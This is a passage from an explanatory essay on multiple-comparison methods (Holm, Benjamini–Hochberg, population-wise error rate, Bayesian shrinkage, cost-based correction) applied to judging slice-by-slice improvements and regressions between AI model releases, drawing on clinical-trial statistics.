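| History | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | Neither |
| Hindi | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.045 | Neither |
| Poetry | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Neither |

Both thresholds become less strict down the list, but for different reasons. Holm divides 0.05 by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected, which is six when it reaches Spanish. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more risk on Spanish because a false claim there would be only one of five, and the other four are well supported. If coding, mathematics, science and law had not improved, Benjamini–Hochberg would make no claims, even with the same Spanish results.

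A report with many easily detected improvements is therefore more likely to include doubtful ones. Suppose ten of 20 independent slices have gains too large to miss and the other ten have not changed. On average, 2.5% of the developer's claims are false, but 24% of such reports contain at least one false claim. An unchanged Spanish slice is reported as improved about 3% of the time, compared with 0.5% under Holm.

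This also creates a loophole. If the developer adds ten slices on which the new model is certain to do better, the threshold for finance rises from 0.035 to 0.0425, and the developer can then claim an improvement on finance. Holm's threshold for finance stays the same. Fixing the slices in advance only partly closes the loophole, because developers often know beforehand where a model will improve.

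The FDR works best for a long list that people use as a whole. A developer who tests 100 languages could publish the ones that improved and state that, on average, at most one in 20 is a mistake. (The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.)

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) does little to help find a single damaged slice. If only one of the 20 slices has got worse, its p-value usually has to pass the first threshold, 0.05/20, which is the Bonferroni level. The chance of detecting a true 3-point drop is therefore still about 25%. Allowing an FDR of 20% raises it to about 42%, still well below the 68% without correction.

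### The risk to a randomly chosen person

Brannath, Hillner and Rohmeyer (2020), in *A liberal type I error rate for studies in precision medicine*, start from the observation that a false finding about one group of patients does not affect patients outside it. Their population-wise error rate (PWER) is the probability that a randomly chosen person is affected by at least one false finding. Write $\pi_J$ for the share of people to whom exactly the tests in the set $J$ apply. Then

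$$\mathrm{PWER} = \sum_J \pi_J \, P(\text{at least one false rejection among the tests in } J).$$

Suppose the 20 slices are languages, each person uses one of them, and the new model has improved in none. With every test at 0.05, the PWER is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{20} \pi_j \times 0.05 = 0.05,$$

because the shares add up to 1. The familywise error rate is 64%, but no user faces more than a 5% chance of a false claim about their own language. Under this criterion, disjoint slices with one test each need no correction.

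Adding an overall test changes the calculation slightly, because two claims now apply to each person. If all the tests use the same level, that level must be about 0.026, and a 500-item slice needs a measured gain of 2.75 points. Under familywise control with alpha shared equally, the slice would need a gain of 4.0 points.

Capabilities fit the criterion less well than languages do, because the same person may write code, ask medical questions and use Spanish. If three unchanged slices apply to each person and each is tested at the 0.05 level, the PWER is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%. Lowering it to 5% would require testing each slice at 0.017. If everyone uses every slice, the PWER equals the familywise error rate.

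In clinical trials, the savings depend on the overlap in the same way. In one example from Brannath and colleagues, two separate trials enrol equally large populations, and 40% of all the patients belong to both. Compared with no correction, controlling the PWER requires about 10% more patients and familywise control requires 21% more. They also simulate a trial that tests every combination of up to eight patient groups. With four groups, half of which benefit equally, power is 53% under PWER control and 44% under familywise control. Brannath and colleagues find that holding the PWER at 2.5% gives a familywise error rate of 3.6% to 4.5% when no treatment works.

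### Whether small groups bear more of the risk

Weighting by population share can leave minorities poorly protected, because an error that affects few people adds little to the average. A developer could abuse this. If a minority makes up 5% of users, the developer could test its slice at 0.50 and the majority's at 0.026, and the PWER would still be 5%. If the model had not improved for the minority, the developer would then have up to a 50% chance of claiming that it had. Luschei and Brannath (2026), in *Multiple type I error concepts for clinical trials with overlapping populations*, make the same point with two groups of equal size, one tested at three times the level of the other.

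Brannath and colleagues recommend the same critical value for every test. This fully resolves the objection for disjoint slices, because each group has the same 5% risk regardless of its size.

Overlapping groups remain a problem. In an example from Luschei and Brannath with a limit of 2.5%, patients in either of two overlapping groups have a 2.8% chance of being affected by a false finding. Adding an unrelated third group that makes up 75% of patients raises that chance to 3.3%. Only one test applies to the third group, so its members' chance is below the limit, which allows the chance for the other patients to rise further above it.

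People who belong to many groups at once have the highest risk, and such combinations are often rare. In a model release, these people might be older Hindi speakers who ask medical questions. Luschei and Brannath (2024), in *The effect of estimating prevalences on the population-wise error rate*, find that the highest risk for any combination averages at most about twice the limit in most of their simulations. But in simulated trials with six populations where the sample happened to include nobody from at least one combination, the highest risk averaged 12.6%, five times the limit. Giving every combination a minimum weight lowered it to 7.2%.

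The 2026 paper proposes limiting the average risk within each target population separately, so that a low risk in a large group can no longer offset a high risk in a small one. In simulations with three overlapping populations, this lowers the highest risk from an average of 4.5% to 3.3%. When one treatment is tested in all three populations, the method requires 21% more patients than no correction, compared with 11% more for the original PWER and 29% more for familywise control.

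### Pulling slice estimates towards the average

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the slices as related and estimates them together. Noisy results move towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest version, with a measured difference $d$ on a slice, an average difference $\mu$ across slices, and true differences that vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$,

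$$\text{estimate} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}\,(d - \mu).$$

Suppose the new model gains 2 points on average and $\tau$ is 1 point. A 500-item slice has a standard error of 1.41 points, so the fraction is $1/(1+2)$, or one third. A measured gain of 5 points becomes an estimated gain of 3. The uncertainty also falls, from 1.41 points to 0.82, because each slice borrows information from the other 19. (Herlihy and colleagues' regression for intersectional groups borrows in a similar way.)

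HiBayES is a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, group repeated answers within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. They recommend the package particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, as happens when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars to run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, on an agent benchmark, its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters.

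With more data, the advantage may be small. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes a two-model comparison in which the hierarchical Bayesian model found differences across subdomains similar to those from ordinary t-tests, though it described their uncertainty more fully.

Luettgau and colleagues also state that the estimates need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single statistical model produces them all. This holds for the error rate averaged over all announced improvements, but not for the error rate on slices that did not improve. Suppose the developer announces an improvement wherever the model gives it at least a 95% probability. With an average gain of 2 points and $\tau$ of 1, at least 95% of the announcements would be right on average, because very few slices fail to improve under these assumptions. But practically any measured gain would be enough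 for an announcement, since the results on the other slices already make an improvement likely. A slice that has not changed would therefore be announced as improved almost half the time.

The formula can hide real losses in the same way. If Spanish falls by a measured 3 points, the formula gives an estimated gain of 0.3 points. In practice the model estimates $\tau$ from the data, and a slice so far from the others increases that estimate. The estimated drop for Spanish would then be about 0.7 points, still much smaller than the measured drop. The same 95% rule would require a measured drop of roughly 4.3 points to raise an alarm, slightly more than Bonferroni requires, and would catch a true 3-point drop about a fifth of the time.

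Trial statisticians have studied this risk. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a lymphoma trial in which the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by about a third (hazard ratio 0.66). In low-risk patients the hazard ratio was 1.17, which points towards harm, though the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. Six versions of shrinkage moved it to between 0.68 and 0.89, all on the side of benefit. Nobody knows whether the raw or the shrunken estimates are right for those patients, but a reader who saw only the shrunken ones would not learn that the raw result pointed towards harm.

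Their simulations show both a benefit and a drawback of shrinkage. In one scenario with 25 overlapping subgroups, the drug does nothing for a single subgroup that contains 30% of patients. Ordinary estimates rank that subgroup last 51% of the time, and shrunken estimates do so 63% to 67% of the time. But the shrunken estimates' 95% intervals for its effect contain the true value only 73% to 93% of the time, because the model pulls the estimate towards the drug's average benefit. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) similarly finds that a standard hierarchical model gives efficient but overconfident estimates of subgroup averages in large school assessments.

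The ranking improves partly because, when subgroups differ in size, shrinkage keeps the small ones from looking worst merely through noise. If all 20 slices have the same size and noise, the simple formula above leaves their order unchanged. Wolbers and colleagues still conclude that some shrinkage is better than none and recommend adding shrunken estimates to the usual plots of subgroup results. They also allow analysts to leave a subgroup out of the shrinkage when there is a strong reason to expect a different effect. For example, a developer who has cut the amount of Hindi in the training data has such a reason to estimate Hindi separately.

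### Correction that depends on costs

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, ask why anyone should correct for multiple tests, since making more decisions of any kind brings more mistakes. They answer that without a correction, a company could profit from testing many useless treatments and waiting for a lucky result.

Suppose a company earns $b$ for each rejected null hypothesis and pays $C$ to run a study with $m$ tests, each at level $a$. If none of the treatments works, its expected reward is $bma$. A regulator who wants to make such a study unprofitable has to set

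$$a = \frac{C}{bm}.$$

If the cost is the same for any number of tests, $a$ falls in proportion to $1/m$, which is the Bonferroni correction. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of tests, $m$ cancels and no correction is needed. Drug trials fall in between. Using published trial costs, and 5% as the right level for a single test, Viviano and colleagues calculate 3.2% for two tests, 2.6% for three and never less than 1.4%. The same cost pattern implies about 1.6% for 20 tests, where Bonferroni gives 0.25%. In field experiments in economics, costs rise only slowly with the number of treatments, so the correction is almost as strict as the standard one.

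A release comparison is usually closer to the fixed-cost case, because testing another slice costs almost nothing once the suite exists. Hand-graded expert tasks are an exception, since each new slice requires more paid work. The formula can be stricter than Bonferroni. For example, if a claimed improvement is worth \$1 million to the developer and testing all 20 slices costs \$10,000, the formula gives a level of 0.0005 per slice. The argument also applies across studies that share costs, so it offers some support for a shared alpha allowance over releases tested on the same items.

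The model fits a developer's announcement better than the release decision. It assumes that each finding leads to a separate decision, such as approving a drug for one group, and that the company names its tests in advance. The reward $b$ is hard to estimate for a claim like "better at Spanish".

### Loosening alpha when both tests must succeed

The same economists wrote to the FDA about its guidance on multiple endpoints. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, consider a drug that needs a significant effect on both of two endpoints. If the tests are independent and each runs at 0.025, a drug with no effect on either endpoint passes both with probability $0.025^2$, or 0.0006. They suggest that each test could instead run at $\sqrt{0.025}$, or 0.158, which brings the chance of a mistaken approval up to 2.5% and gives much more power.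 (The comment prints this as 0.025%.)

The calculation holds only for a drug that affects neither endpoint. If the drug has a large effect on the first endpoint and none on the second, it passes the first test almost every time and the second 15.8% of the time, so the chance of a mistaken approval is nearly 16%, more than six times the limit. The FDA rejects this kind of loosening in its guidance because a drug's sponsor must establish each required effect.

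By the same reasoning, a developer testing the claim that none of 20 slices has got worse by 3 points or more would run each test at level $0.05^{1/20}$, or 0.86, which is absurdly lenient. A slice could then pass with a measured drop of 4.5 points. If Spanish had really fallen by 3 points and the other slices had not changed, the developer would declare every slice acceptable about 85% of the time.

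The comment is more persuasive about subgroups. To approve a drug for women, a regulator needs evidence that it works in women, and evidence in men is neither necessary nor sufficient. Niehaus and colleagues therefore ask the FDA to start with the decisions that the tests inform. They add that the agency will almost certainly make at least one Type I error across all its decisions, yet nobody proposes a correction that covers every drug it reviews.

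### Public claims, release holds and internal screening

An announcement that names the slices that improved needs familywise control, because customers and reporters can repeat any one claim without the rest. The case for familywise control is weaker when a notice goes only to users of one language. The PWER justifies an uncorrected test for such a notice, provided the developer sends it whatever the result and does not advertise only the successes. For a table of 100 languages, a stated false discovery rate is more useful than a threshold so strict that the table omits most real improvements.

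The main danger in deciding whether to hold a release is missing a loss. Controlling the FDR or the PWER does not limit that risk when the tests look for regressions. Non-inferiority tests do limit it, and for small slices the fallback is to use uncorrected alarms and fresh items. A shrunken estimate near zero is not enough reason to dismiss an alarm. If the developer can keep the predecessor running for Spanish alone, each slice becomes a separate decision, much like approving a drug only for women, and there is less reason to correct across slices.

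Internal screening can do without a significance threshold. Suppose one of 20 slices has fallen by 3 points, the rest have not changed, and engineers have time to examine three. If they choose the three with the largest measured drops, they will include the slice that fell about 83% of the time. When slices differ greatly in size, it is better to rank them by shrunken estimates and show the raw differences alongside. If the number of slices examined can vary, Benjamini–Hochberg at a loose level such as 20% limits the share of wasted investigations, though it will often miss a loss confined to one slice.
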